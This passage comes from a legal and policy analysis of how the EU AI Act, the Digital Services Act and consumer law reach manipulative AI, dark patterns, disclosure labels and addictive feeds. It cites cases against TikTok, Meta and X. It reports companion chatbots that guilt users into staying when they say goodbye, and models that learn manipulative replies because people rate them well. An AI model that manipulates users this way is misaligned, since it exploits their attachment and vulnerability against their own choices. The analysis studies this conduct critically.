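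Defaults account for 88% of the results in the meta-analysis. They may still work when disclosed because people often take a default as advice from whoever set it. De Ridder and colleagues describe experiments in which a default for choosing university courses worked better when students learned that the administration had set it. The same reason would not extend to other stimuli, since a chatbot's plea is not advice and an advert is advice only in a loose sense.

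The last reason is that researchers mostly nudge people towards things like charity, climate protection and healthy food. Few participants would object to those aims once they knew them, but the airline preselects a seat because it wants the money. Three of the exceptions in Michaelsen's review are interesting in this light:

- Steffel and colleagues asked people to imagine acquiring an apartment with certain extras already selected. Disclosure reduced the choice of luxury extras, but not of environmentally friendly ones.
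- Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz told people what others chose in order to steer them towards a risky lottery. Disclosure made this less effective.
- Gråd and colleagues preselected a donation to charity from a 50-cent bonus. Disclosure cut the share of people who gave from 62% to 50%.

The charity result doesn't fit the pattern, and two experiments with hypothetical or artificial choices are weak evidence. Still, they suggest that people discount a nudge when the disclosure gives them a reason to. This is compatible with De Ridder and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from other studies, that nudges fail when they steer people towards something they do not want. On that view, a notice saying "We preselected a seat because most people then pay for one" could cost the airline a good deal of money if passengers read it.

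This is less reassuring about tailored stimuli, because a default applies to everyone, including many people who don't want what it offers, whereas a targeting system is built to find people who already partly want the product.

### What changes outside the laboratory

Warnings in experiments are hard to miss. Spearing and colleagues displayed theirs alone for at least five seconds, and Carrella's participants had to close a popup. Small labels at the edge of a busy screen will probably have less effect. People also can't make up for a missed label by looking closely. In an experiment described in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024), 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, when guessing would have given 20%.

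Labels can also affect trust in genuine and unlabelled content. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some participants saw a *real* video of the official's confession with a warning that it was a deepfake. Because of the video, 66% of them judged him guilty, compared with 90% of those who saw it without a warning. Politicians caught on camera could exploit this by claiming that the footage is fake. Vague warnings have a related drawback. Participants who were only reminded that deepfakes exist were no more likely to think the video was fake, but still relied on it less. Spearing and colleagues also mention evidence that when some misleading items carry labels, people may assume that the unlabelled ones are accurate.

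Labels could become more or less effective with longer exposure. Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes and none ran for months, so participants had little time to learn from labels or grow tired of them. Cookie banners are a discouraging precedent, since many people now dismiss them without reading them.

Field experiments could settle some of this, but only two of the studies in the meta-analysis by Bruns and colleagues were field studies with real consequences for the choosers. *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* tested food-counter nudges that made healthy food easier to reach, more noticeable or apparently more popular. Michaelsen reports that a sign disclosing the nudges made no difference to what people chose. *Defaults at Work*, an experiment with office workers and standing desks, noted that nobody had yet tested disclosure in a real workplace.

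Disclosure may affect people's trust in whoever is influencing them more than it affects their choices. Michaelsen describes studies in which people thought worse of whoever had nudged them if they found out afterwards, although some studies found no such damage when the disclosure came first. A company may therefore lose little trust by disclosing a manipulative design at the start, but it could lose a lot if a journalist exposes the design later. Advert archives and researchers' access to data create the risk of exposure, even if the people who saw the adverts never read a label.

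Labels can also be useful even if they change nobody's mind. A survey in *AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues, 2024) found that Dutch news readers want to know an article's source whether or not its subject is controversial. The researchers argue that readers should be able to choose between human and AI authors. Readers who use labels to avoid AI-written news will not see the stimulus, but an experiment that makes everyone read the same message cannot detect this benefit.

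### Disclosures worth testing next

None of these experiments told people that a system had inferred a passing weakness and was acting on it. Openness to experience and extraversion are stable traits, and neither is a vulnerability. A proper test of the candid label would have to reach people while they felt insecure, because a warning that works on calm survey participants may not work then. It would also have to compare the candid label with the short one, because the DSA gives platforms some room to choose between roughly those two kinds of explanation. Ethics committees would be right to worry about the group that sees the advert without any label, but researchers could reduce the risk by advertising something harmless, such as a free magazine.

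An equally useful experiment would cover the pleading chatbot and pose fewer difficulties. New groups could receive the promise of "one more thing" from De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, together with one of three notices:

- "I am an AI." This discloses the origin, and the AI Act already requires something like it.
- "This reply is meant to keep you in the app." This discloses the aim.
- "Replies like this keep people here about six times as long." This discloses the technique and its effect in the original experiment.

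If a notice halved the influence, people would send about 1.9 further messages, halfway between the 0.23 that followed a friendly farewell and the 3.6 that followed the promise alone. If the AI notice left the number near 3.6 and the notice about the aim brought it down to 1, the law would be requiring companies to disclose the wrong fact, and lawmakers could fix that by requiring a better notice. If all three notices left it near 3.6, Cohen's pessimism about informed users would have much firmer support. The companies that run these apps are best placed to find out, because they control the wording and already record when people leave.

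## How far does the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques reach?

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems regardless of what their makers disclose. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. Both apply to providers and deployers, and the fine for a breach can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaching a transparency duty. Because the bans apply only to AI systems, they do not cover the airline's seat page as long as people designed it and every visitor sees the same layout.

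The European Commission explained both bans in its February 2025 guidelines, and a later version, the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, is dated 29 July 2025. Like the transparency guidelines, they do not bind the courts. In the February text, the Commission wants the bans read narrowly because the fines are so high, but it reads them broadly on the question of intent.

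### How the draft changed

Cohen thought neither ban in the Commission's 2021 draft suited the threat. Parliament and Council then rewrote both. Leiser (2024) quotes the draft in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, and the adopted text differs from that draft in five main ways.

| Element | Draft of 2021 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques, point (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
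| Link to distorted behaviour, both points | The system works "in order to" distort behaviour | Distortion is the objective or the effect |
| Quality of the decision, point (a) | No separate condition | The technique appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision |
| Harm, both points | Physical or psychological | Significant, and it may be financial |
| Source of the vulnerability, point (b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |

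The longer list of techniques largely resolves Cohen's complaint about hidden content, since a system can now breach point (a) with messages everyone can see. But the conditions about informed decisions and significant harm give a company two more ways to defend itself.

### What a regulator has to prove

The European Commission lists four conditions for point (a), all of which must hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
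2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The distorted behaviour causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

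There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this as a fifth condition.

The European Commission uses *subliminal* to cover much more than images shown too briefly to see. The term also covers influence that people perceive, if they remain unaware of how it works or how it affects their decision. The Commission's examples include images hidden inside other images, like Cohen's dollar bill in the lettuce, and "misdirection", which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. Using AI to put the airline's free option where each visitor was least likely to look would fit that description fairly well.

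*Manipulative* techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation, while *deceptive* ones present false or misleading information. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to scam people.

In the Commission's online edition of the AI Act, *Recital 29* extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. Unlike Cohen's definition of manipulation, the Act therefore does not require the influence to be hidden. It could protect even the reader who understands the candid label and buys the supplement anyway. A regulator would still have to show that the reader could not resist, and the experiments on warnings do not establish this. They show that some influence remains on average, but every participant might have been able to resist by trying harder.

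*Material distortion* means a substantial influence. The European Commission takes the test from consumer law, under which a practice need only be capable of changing a decision. Authorities usually judge this by the effect on the average consumer. When manipulation is highly personalised, however, they may instead examine its effect on specific individuals, which partly answers Cohen's objection to the average-consumer standard.

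An *informed decision* requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system might affect one's own behaviour. Franklin and colleagues proposed a similar definition in 2023, but theirs also required that the decision be free from manipulation. This requirement would make the condition circular, because any proven manipulation would automatically make the decision uninformed.

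The requirement of *significant harm* excludes the most cases. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider its severity, duration and reversibility, the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. Harm can also build up over time, but the European Commission says the effect on each individual must be material. Suppose that an AI-built seat-selection page led two million passengers to pay €10 each for seats they did not want. The airline would gain €20 million without causing any one passenger significant harm.

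The same condition excludes beneficial manipulation from the ban. The guidelines exempt a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking, because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort of quitting.

### Whose purpose does "purposefully" refer to?

Point (a) does not require intent to distort behaviour, because the words "or the effect" also cover unintended distortion. Under Recital 29, intent to cause harm is not required either. The text is less clear about whether someone must intend to use a manipulative technique, since a technique that is neither subliminal nor deceptive has to be "purposefully" manipulative.

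A company could therefore argue that a technique its system learned by trial and error was not purposeful. Boine (2025), in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, considers the emphasis on purposeful manipulation one reason the ban covers too little. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate.

The European Commission sides with the broader reading. It defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to undermine people's autonomy or "objectively aim" to do so. It adds that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", and that the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the system itself. A system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples or because such techniques earn good ratings from people. Williams and colleagues demonstrated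 the second route with simulated users.

This reading is probably right. If only deliberate manipulation counted, the words "or the effect" would add little, because deliberate manipulators nearly always aim to change people's behaviour. But the argument is not conclusive, since the words would still matter for subliminal and deceptive techniques. A court that followed the Commission's advice to read the bans narrowly might still require a person's intent.

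Even on the broad reading, manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, provided that the company has taken appropriate steps against significant harm. The European Commission treats a chatbot that occasionally invents facts in much the same way, if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The guidelines do not specify how often manipulative behaviour can occur and still count as incidental. A guilt-inducing reply might qualify if the chatbot gave it to one goodbye in a thousand, but hardly if it gave it to one in three and the company had measured this and kept the reply.

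Failing to check for harm gives a company only limited protection, because authorities should ask whether it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, judged by objective standards, and not only what its staff knew. After the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a company that checked only averages would struggle to argue that harm to a vulnerable minority was unforeseeable. A company is still not responsible for factors outside its control, such as a bereavement that changes how a user behaves.

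### What a label is worth as a defence

Complying with Article 50 lowers the risk of breaching Article 5 but does not remove it. The European Commission calls visible labels on deepfakes and chatbots a "mitigating measure" that makes deception and harmful distortion less likely. It accepts in a footnote that these techniques may distort behaviour despite the label, in which case the ban can apply if its other conditions hold. Leaving a deepfake unlabelled may breach both articles.

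The strength of this defence should depend on the technique. A label can make people less likely to be deceived about who or what is speaking, but it gives a company little defence if the technique exploits loneliness or a fondness for unfinished stories.

The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, and the standard they set goes beyond Article 50. According to the European Commission, lawful persuasion involves explaining the system's objectives and functioning, giving accurate information and not exploiting vulnerabilities. In one of its examples of manipulation, which is close to the timed advert, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are more likely to buy. The label "This is an advert chosen for you" would not turn the supplement advert into lawful persuasion. The candid label would supply the missing explanation,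 but the platform would still be exploiting a vulnerability.

### A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old

If the platform times the supplement advert for two users who feel equally insecure, one aged 17 and the other 19, the law protects them differently.

For the 17-year-old, a regulator can use point (b), which requires it to show that the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, materially distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The regulator does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or prove that the advert impaired an informed decision. The European Commission reasons that children have less capacity for such decisions. It also recommends caution in cases of doubt, because a risk that is acceptable for adults often isn't for children. It mentions eating disorders and body dissatisfaction among the harms that addictive systems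 may cause in the young.

The 19-year-old is no longer a child, and insecurity is neither a disability nor a social or economic situation. The Commission excludes loneliness and grievances from point (b) because anyone can experience them. Feeling bad for an evening is not a disability, but a long-standing eating disorder might be, because disability can include a long-term mental impairment.

Point (b) does cover some temporary weaknesses, which can include over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment. The European Commission gives the example of predatory loan adverts that target poor postcodes. An advert timed to somebody's debts may therefore fall under the ban while one timed to their shame about their body does not, even if the two systems are very similar.

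According to Leiser, Parliament wanted to protect people's known or predicted personality traits, and Franklin and colleagues urged protection for whole "psychometric profiles", but the final list includes neither. Protecting personality traits would have helped against adverts tailored to extraverts, but it would not clearly have covered a temporary mood that a platform detects, because personality is fairly stable.

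Cohen's criticism that the draft treated vulnerability as a property of groups therefore still applies to point (b). Point (a) fills part of the gap, because the European Commission says in its guidelines that it covers personalised messages that exploit individual vulnerabilities and may cover the exploitation of loneliness. But this protection comes from the guidelines, not the Act's text, and the 19-year-old's case requires more proof than the 17-year-old's.

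### The critics' best argument concerns harm

Several of the ban's critics wrote before the Commission had interpreted the text. Leiser worked from a leaked draft of the final agreement and found the phrase "beyond a person's consciousness" too vague to enforce. He sometimes writes as if every prohibited technique had to be subliminal, which the adopted text does not require. The broad reading of "effect" answers some of these objections and some of Boine's.

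It does not answer the objection about harm. Leiser notes that economic or political manipulation remains lawful under the Act unless it leads to harm, and that it will be hard to show that the manipulation caused the harm. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, accepts that an effect without intent can trigger the ban, but finds "significant harm" so poorly defined that it is unclear how much disinformation it covers. If a system tricks people into changing their vote, they have lost no money and may feel fine. The European Commission mentions damage to democracy and society, but mainly as something that can worsen individual harms.

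Denemark wants harm to include serious interference with free will, autonomy or informed decision-making. This would protect the deceived voter, but it would also make the fourth condition nearly redundant, since the third already requires an appreciable loss of the ability to decide. A court is unlikely to assume that Parliament and Council added a condition that has no effect. A lawmaker who thinks the loss of autonomy is bad enough in itself would do better to remove the harm condition.

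Boine proposes to redefine manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". This definition fits the timed advert, which uses a teenager's insecurity to get them to spend money, and it does not require concealment. But a regulator would need to know what is against a person's interests, and the 19-year-old who bought the supplement may insist that it was a good idea. Franklin and colleagues argue that the Act should protect preferences as well as behaviour, which raises a related difficulty, because people might not complain about a system that has gradually changed what they want.

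### The companion that pleads with its users

The companion chatbot meets the first condition if its provider offers it in the EU. The plea "You're leaving already?" also looks like a manipulative technique, because it uses guilt and attachment to keep people from leaving just after they have said they want to. The promise of "one more thing" may also be deceptive if the system has nothing to tell. On the Commission's reading, it does not matter whether developers wrote these replies or the model learned them.

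The provider might argue that messages pressing users to stay when they say goodbye are incidental. That would be implausible for PolyBuzz and Talkie, which sent them at more than half of all farewells. Chai sent them far less often and would have a better argument if it could also point to safeguards. A notice that the user is talking to an AI would be a weak defence, since it doesn't remove the user's guilt about leaving.

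Distortion is harder to judge. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the promise kept people 82 seconds longer than a friendly farewell did. The promise clearly changed what they did, but so short a delay is arguably minor. The delay would be more serious if it happened at every goodbye. Five goodbyes a day would add nearly seven minutes, or about 42 hours a year, if the effect stayed the same. A single session cannot show whether it does, since users might learn to ignore the trick.

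The case is most likely to fail on the harm requirement. The European Commission describes two adult companions, only one of which can breach the ban. That one makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicidal behaviour among the possible results. The other has human-like features that make it more engaging, but uses no other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The pleading companion falls between them because it uses a manipulative practice, but nobody has shown that the practice makes people ill.

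A regulator would therefore need months of evidence about real users. It could compare people who received pleading replies with people who received friendly ones, and look for lost sleep, withdrawal from friends or failed attempts to stop using the app. The ban covers harm that is reasonably likely, so the regulator could act before serious harm occurred. But without evidence of harm or likely harm, the farewell message to a healthy adult is probably lawful under Article 5, even though it is one of the clearest cases of manipulation in the research.

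The provider's position is weaker if children use the app. Under point (b), the European Commission describes systems that simulate human emotions, foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they stay, and warns that this may lead to anxiety and dependency. The same plea could therefore be lawful when the companion sends it to a lonely 30-year-old but unlawful when it sends it to a 13-year-old.

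### Enforcement and the first review

The bans have applied since February 2025, but for a long time nobody could enforce them. According to the European Commission's first yearly review of the list of bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026. In May, member states were still choosing the authorities responsible for enforcement. The review found no reported breaches of Article 5 by then, according to *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), from the Portuguese government portal digitalGOV. That is weak evidence that companies were complying.

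Most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need to change the bans, largely because they had no experience of applying them. The European Commission would consider an amendment only if a harmful practice was covered by neither the existing list nor other EU laws.

Smith (2026) reports in *The Commission reviewed its AI list* that the Commission decided to monitor chatbots for self-help and emotional support and collect more evidence about them. Smith notes that these chatbots also fall outside the Act's high-risk category, and that data protection authorities have already taken major action against a company in this field. Anyone who believes that such a chatbot breaches Article 5 can now complain to a national authority, which may also investigate on its own initiative.

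### Duties on the underlying model

The AI Act can also affect manipulation before a company builds a chatbot or an advertising system. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate their models and assess and mitigate systemic risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, treats harmful manipulation as one of these risks.

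This duty comes closer to regulating stimuli than any label does, because a developer can reduce the risk only by changing the model or restricting what people do with it. For example, the developer might stop rewarding replies that keep users talking after they have said goodbye, which would benefit every app that runs on the model. But an app's own developers can put the manipulation back with a few lines of instructions, and many companions may run on models too small for the duty to cover. Denemark finds the Act's own duties vague and criticises the lack of concrete benchmarks, so the duty's effect depends heavily on what developers choose to measure.

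### Bans on what a system produces

The newest bans in Article 5 require no proof of an effect on behaviour or of harm. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amending regulation, bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, had reported the Commission's view that the earlier bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, such practices had to end by 2 December 2026.

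A provider breaches the new rules if its system is intended to produce this material. It also breaches them if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that can be obtained without significant technical changes. A deployer breaches them only by using a system to produce the material. A provider cannot excuse itself by denying that it wanted the result. The same is true under the guidelines on learned manipulation, but here the rule is in the Act itself.

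An inspector can test for such a breach by asking the system for prohibited images and checking whether it refuses. Testing whether a companion app pleads with users who say goodbye would be almost as easy, as the audit of such apps showed. Deciding which replies to forbid is harder. A sexual image of an identifiable person who has not consented is objectionable in itself, but "You're leaving already?" may be harmless from a character in a comedy game and cruel from a companion app whose user has nobody else to talk to.

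## How far do the Digital Services Act's design rules reach?

To stop a manipulative design under the AI Act, a regulator has to show that it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 25 of the DSA bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users and sets no such condition. According to the text in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025), Article 25 also bans any other design that materially impairs users' ability to make free and informed decisions.

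Article 25's ban applies whether or not the interface uses AI. It doesn't require intent either, because the DSA's recitals describe dark patterns as practices that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". A layout that software found by trial and error can therefore breach the ban just as a designer's trick can. Disclosure helps a platform only if it stops the deception or restores the user's ability to choose.

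Article 25 names three practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines:

- giving some options more prominence than others when asking for a decision
- asking people again for a choice they have already made, especially with pop-ups
- making it harder to leave a service than to join it.

In each of these, the layout biases a user's choice. None concerns which posts appear in a feed. Article 25 arguably covers feeds too, since the DSA defines an interface as any software, including websites and apps, and a platform "operates" its feed. But a platform would reply that Parliament and the Council dealt with recommender systems in other articles.

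Cohen had no such ban to assess because the Commission's 2020 draft contained no article devoted to platform design. The think tank interface pointed this out while lawmakers were still negotiating.

### Two limits on the ban

Article 25 applies only to online platforms, and it exempts micro and small enterprises. The airline is not a platform, so Article 25 does not restrict how it arranges its seat page.

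The other limit, which is less obvious but probably matters more, is that Article 25 does not apply to practices "covered by" the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The GDPR governs how a site asks for consent to use personal data. The Directive, the EU's general law on how businesses may treat consumers, governs how they promote and sell things. A large share of what people call dark patterns falls under these two laws.

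How much Article 25 still reaches depends on the word "covered", which could mean every practice within the scope of the two older laws or only the practices they forbid. On the first reading, Article 25 applies mainly to decisions with no commercial side, such as whether to report an illegal post, and to people who use a platform for business. On the second, it would also apply to practices that the older laws permit. The first reading fits the ordinary meaning better, since a law can cover a practice and permit it.

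As a result, the more broadly courts read the Directive, the fewer practices Article 25 covers, and the more enforcement falls to national consumer authorities and courts instead of the Commission.

### What consumer law already forbids

An annex to the Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The Directive also forbids other misleading and aggressive practices. A general clause in Article 5 prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour.

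For any practice not listed in the annex, an authority must show that the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not have taken otherwise. If a practice foreseeably distorts the behaviour only of a group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the authority applies this test to the average member of that group. The test still depends on group membership, and having a bad evening does not make the 19-year-old a member of a vulnerable group.

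The airline's seat page fits the Directive well. Paying for a seat is a transactional decision, and experiments show that preselected options have a large average effect on what people choose. The authority does not have to prove significant harm, so €10 per passenger is enough. For the preselection itself, the EU's air services regulation has an even simpler rule. Since 2008, it has required passengers to opt in to optional extras, and an inspector can check this by opening the page. The small print around the free option still falls under the Directive.

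The Directive is harder to apply to the feed because users don't pay to scroll. Esposito and Ferreira nevertheless argued in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (2024) that it already prohibits much addictive design, features such as endless scrolling or autoplay that are said to promote excessive or compulsive use. They describe "hyper-engaging dark patterns", interfaces that use large amounts of data and people's psychological traits to keep them on a service longer.

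They explain how these patterns work using the Hook Model, a marketing method for making products habit-forming. A trigger, such as a notification, prompts the user to open the app. The reward varies, so the next video may be boring or enjoyable, and anticipating a reward motivates people more than the reward itself. Users then invest something, such as posts or a following, which gives them a reason to return. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the points where users might have stopped.

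The legal argument has four steps:

1. The Court of Justice reads "transactional decision" broadly, to include decisions directly related to a purchase. Esposito and Ferreira extend this to using a platform more often and for longer.
2. Everybody has the psychological weaknesses that these designs exploit, so the designs affect the average consumer and not just vulnerable people.
3. The designs are not misleading practices, because the average consumer would not behave differently if informed about them.
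4. They are aggressive practices, because they exert undue influence. If a court disagreed, the general clause would still apply.

The third step amounts to the stronger reading of Yi and Li's sentence, and Esposito and Ferreira infer it from how such designs work. The disclosure experiments don't support a claim that strong, since warnings removed a good part of deepfakes' influence and none of the experiments included a warning on an endless feed. But the conclusion can hold without the third step, because a practice can exert undue influence even if a warning would help some of the people who encounter it.

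The fourth step is easier to challenge. The Directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A platform has power over what its users see, but it is less clear whether a video that starts by itself amounts to "pressure". A court might find that the general clause fits the case better.

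Esposito and Ferreira cite a review of research on adolescents in which about 10–15% experienced negative effects of social media on their wellbeing, a similar share experienced positive effects, and most experienced little or none. They acknowledge that lawyers have no agreed method for deciding whether such figures meet the Directive's tests. The figures measure harm, but the Directive's tests concern people's decisions, and a feed could keep nearly everyone scrolling for longer while making only a minority unwell. A platform's own trials with and without infinite scroll would be better evidence, but the platform holds them, and Esposito and Ferreira note that the Court's case law currently prevents authorities from shifting the burden of proof to it.

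### Extra protection for children

Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In April 2025, LexisNexis' *EU child online safety* (2025) described the duties of most such services as still being defined. The Commission's guidelines followed that July. They recommend, among other things, that recommender systems prioritise what minors say they want over what their behaviour suggests, and that platforms turn off autoplay and push notifications by default. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies.

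Article 28 also bans platforms outright from showing adverts based on profiling to anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor. The supplement advert timed to a 17-year-old's insecurity is therefore illegal, and no one has to show manipulation, distortion or harm. The nearest equivalent for the 19-year-old is Article 26's ban on adverts that use profiling with sensitive data, such as health data. An inferred eating disorder would count as health data, but a low mood on one night might not.

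The protection depends on the platform knowing the user's age, and the DSA doesn't oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to find out. A 17-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old may well be shown the adverts an adult would see.

### Managing the risks of a design

Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and require them to manage risks rather than banning particular practices. Under Article 34, a company must assess the systemic risks arising from its service at least once a year, and before it launches features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and the company must consider the design of its recommender systems when assessing them. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which may include changes to the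 company's interface, its algorithms or how it presents adverts.

These duties have two advantages for a regulator. The exception for consumer and data protection law limits only Article 25, so the Commission can pursue a commercial design under Article 35 without settling which practices count as "covered" by those laws. The duties also apply to a system's effects on people, so the Commission doesn't have to show that an employee intended them.

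Their weakness is that the company first assesses the risk itself and chooses the remedy. It may keep a risky feature if it reduces the risk enough. The Commission has to show that the assessment or the remedy was inadequate, which can lead to a long dispute over evidence.

### What authorities have attacked

Under the DSA, "preliminary findings" are a formal accusation. The company can inspect the file and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

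| Case | Stage in early December 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| X: verification mark | Fine, December 2025 | Interface |
| X: advert archive, data access | Part of the same decision | Missing disclosure |
| TikTok: addictive design | Preliminary findings, 6 February 2026 | Interface and selection of content |
| Meta: addictive design | Preliminary findings, 10 July 2026 | Interface and selection of content |
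| TikTok: "rabbit holes" | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 | Selection of content |
| Meta: reporting and complaints | Binding commitments, 30 November 2026 | Interface |
| Meta: scam adverts | Preliminary findings, 3 December 2026 | Screening of adverts |
| Bits of Freedom v Meta | Before the Dutch Supreme Court | Interface for choosing a feed |

The Commission fined X €120 million, partly over the blue checkmark beside account names. The mark had once indicated that the company had verified the account holder's identity, but X began selling it without meaningful checks. The Commission treated this as deceptive design under Article 25. The mark is itself a label, so in this case a disclosure misled people.

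Meta's reporting tools also raised an interface problem. In October 2025 the Commission objected to the way Facebook and Instagram handled reports of illegal content and complaints about moderation. Users had needed up to 20 clicks to flag a post, according to the EU's technology chief in CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). Meta has four months to carry out its promises, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. These cases suit Article 25 because they concern decisions that involve little or no selling, and because clicks are easy to count.

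The scam case comes closest to regulating the advert itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive adverts with billions of views in the EU, some of them using AI-generated images of public figures to promote investments. The AI Act requires a label on such images, but a fraudster is unlikely to add one. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, detect fraudulent adverts and make them easy to report. Verification is also a form of disclosure, but to the platform, which can then refuse the advert.

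### Scrolling on autopilot

The February findings against TikTok concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that, in the Commission's view, the app keeps "rewarding" people with new content and may put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this account "categorically false". The maximum fine would be 6% of annual sales. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

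The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists the same four features in Meta's apps. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission thinks Meta should disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real breaks and make its recommender system less dependent on engagement. The piece calls the legal basis contestable and suggests that the announcement is better understood as strategy and symbolism.

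No article of the DSA mentions infinite scroll, and Article 35 leaves the choice of measures to the company. The Commission therefore has a stronger case when it finds that a company barely studied a risk than when it names the features that have to go. But Article 35 also requires the measures to be effective, so a company cannot keep choosing ones that don't work. If breaks that users can dismiss with a tap change nothing, the only options left may be changes to the feed.

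### Down the rabbit hole

The November case against TikTok went further, because it concerned which videos the system chooses. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop much like the 19-year-old's with dieting videos. The more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed supplies, including content about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommender system.

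The harm may come from repetition, even if no single video breaks a rule. This makes the case a good test of whether the law can reach a stimulus that consists only of the order and number of videos. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites two Amnesty International studies that documented how the feed can draw children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content.

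Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company itself recognised that repeated viewing of permitted material may harm wellbeing. TikTok grouped this risk with others, such as dangerous challenges, and rated the group as a whole "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

Isola finds little support for the improvement. TikTok's main safeguard is its "dispersion models", which are meant to prevent runs of similar videos on themes that could become a problem if repeated. The company's report doesn't state how much repetition the models allow. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that *don't* break the rules, so removals cannot show whether it works. TikTok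 also measured how many people adopted the tools that users control, but not what effect those tools had.

The public could learn all this only because the DSA makes very large platforms publish their assessments. That duty exposed a gap in the evidence, and the separate duty in Article 35 to reduce the risk gave the Commission something to enforce. Without Article 35, Isola's criticism would have embarrassed TikTok but had no legal consequences.

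*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok's feed to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and offer more accessible controls. The Commission considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control over what they see.

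None of this has changed the feed yet. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, including one on minors in July 2026, but reports no far-reaching consequences so far. The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024, when the 19-year-old was 16 or 17.

### A choice that would not stay chosen

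A Dutch court moved faster in a case against Meta. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to a feed based on profiling after they had chosen one without it. On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had failed to preserve users' choice, as Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*.

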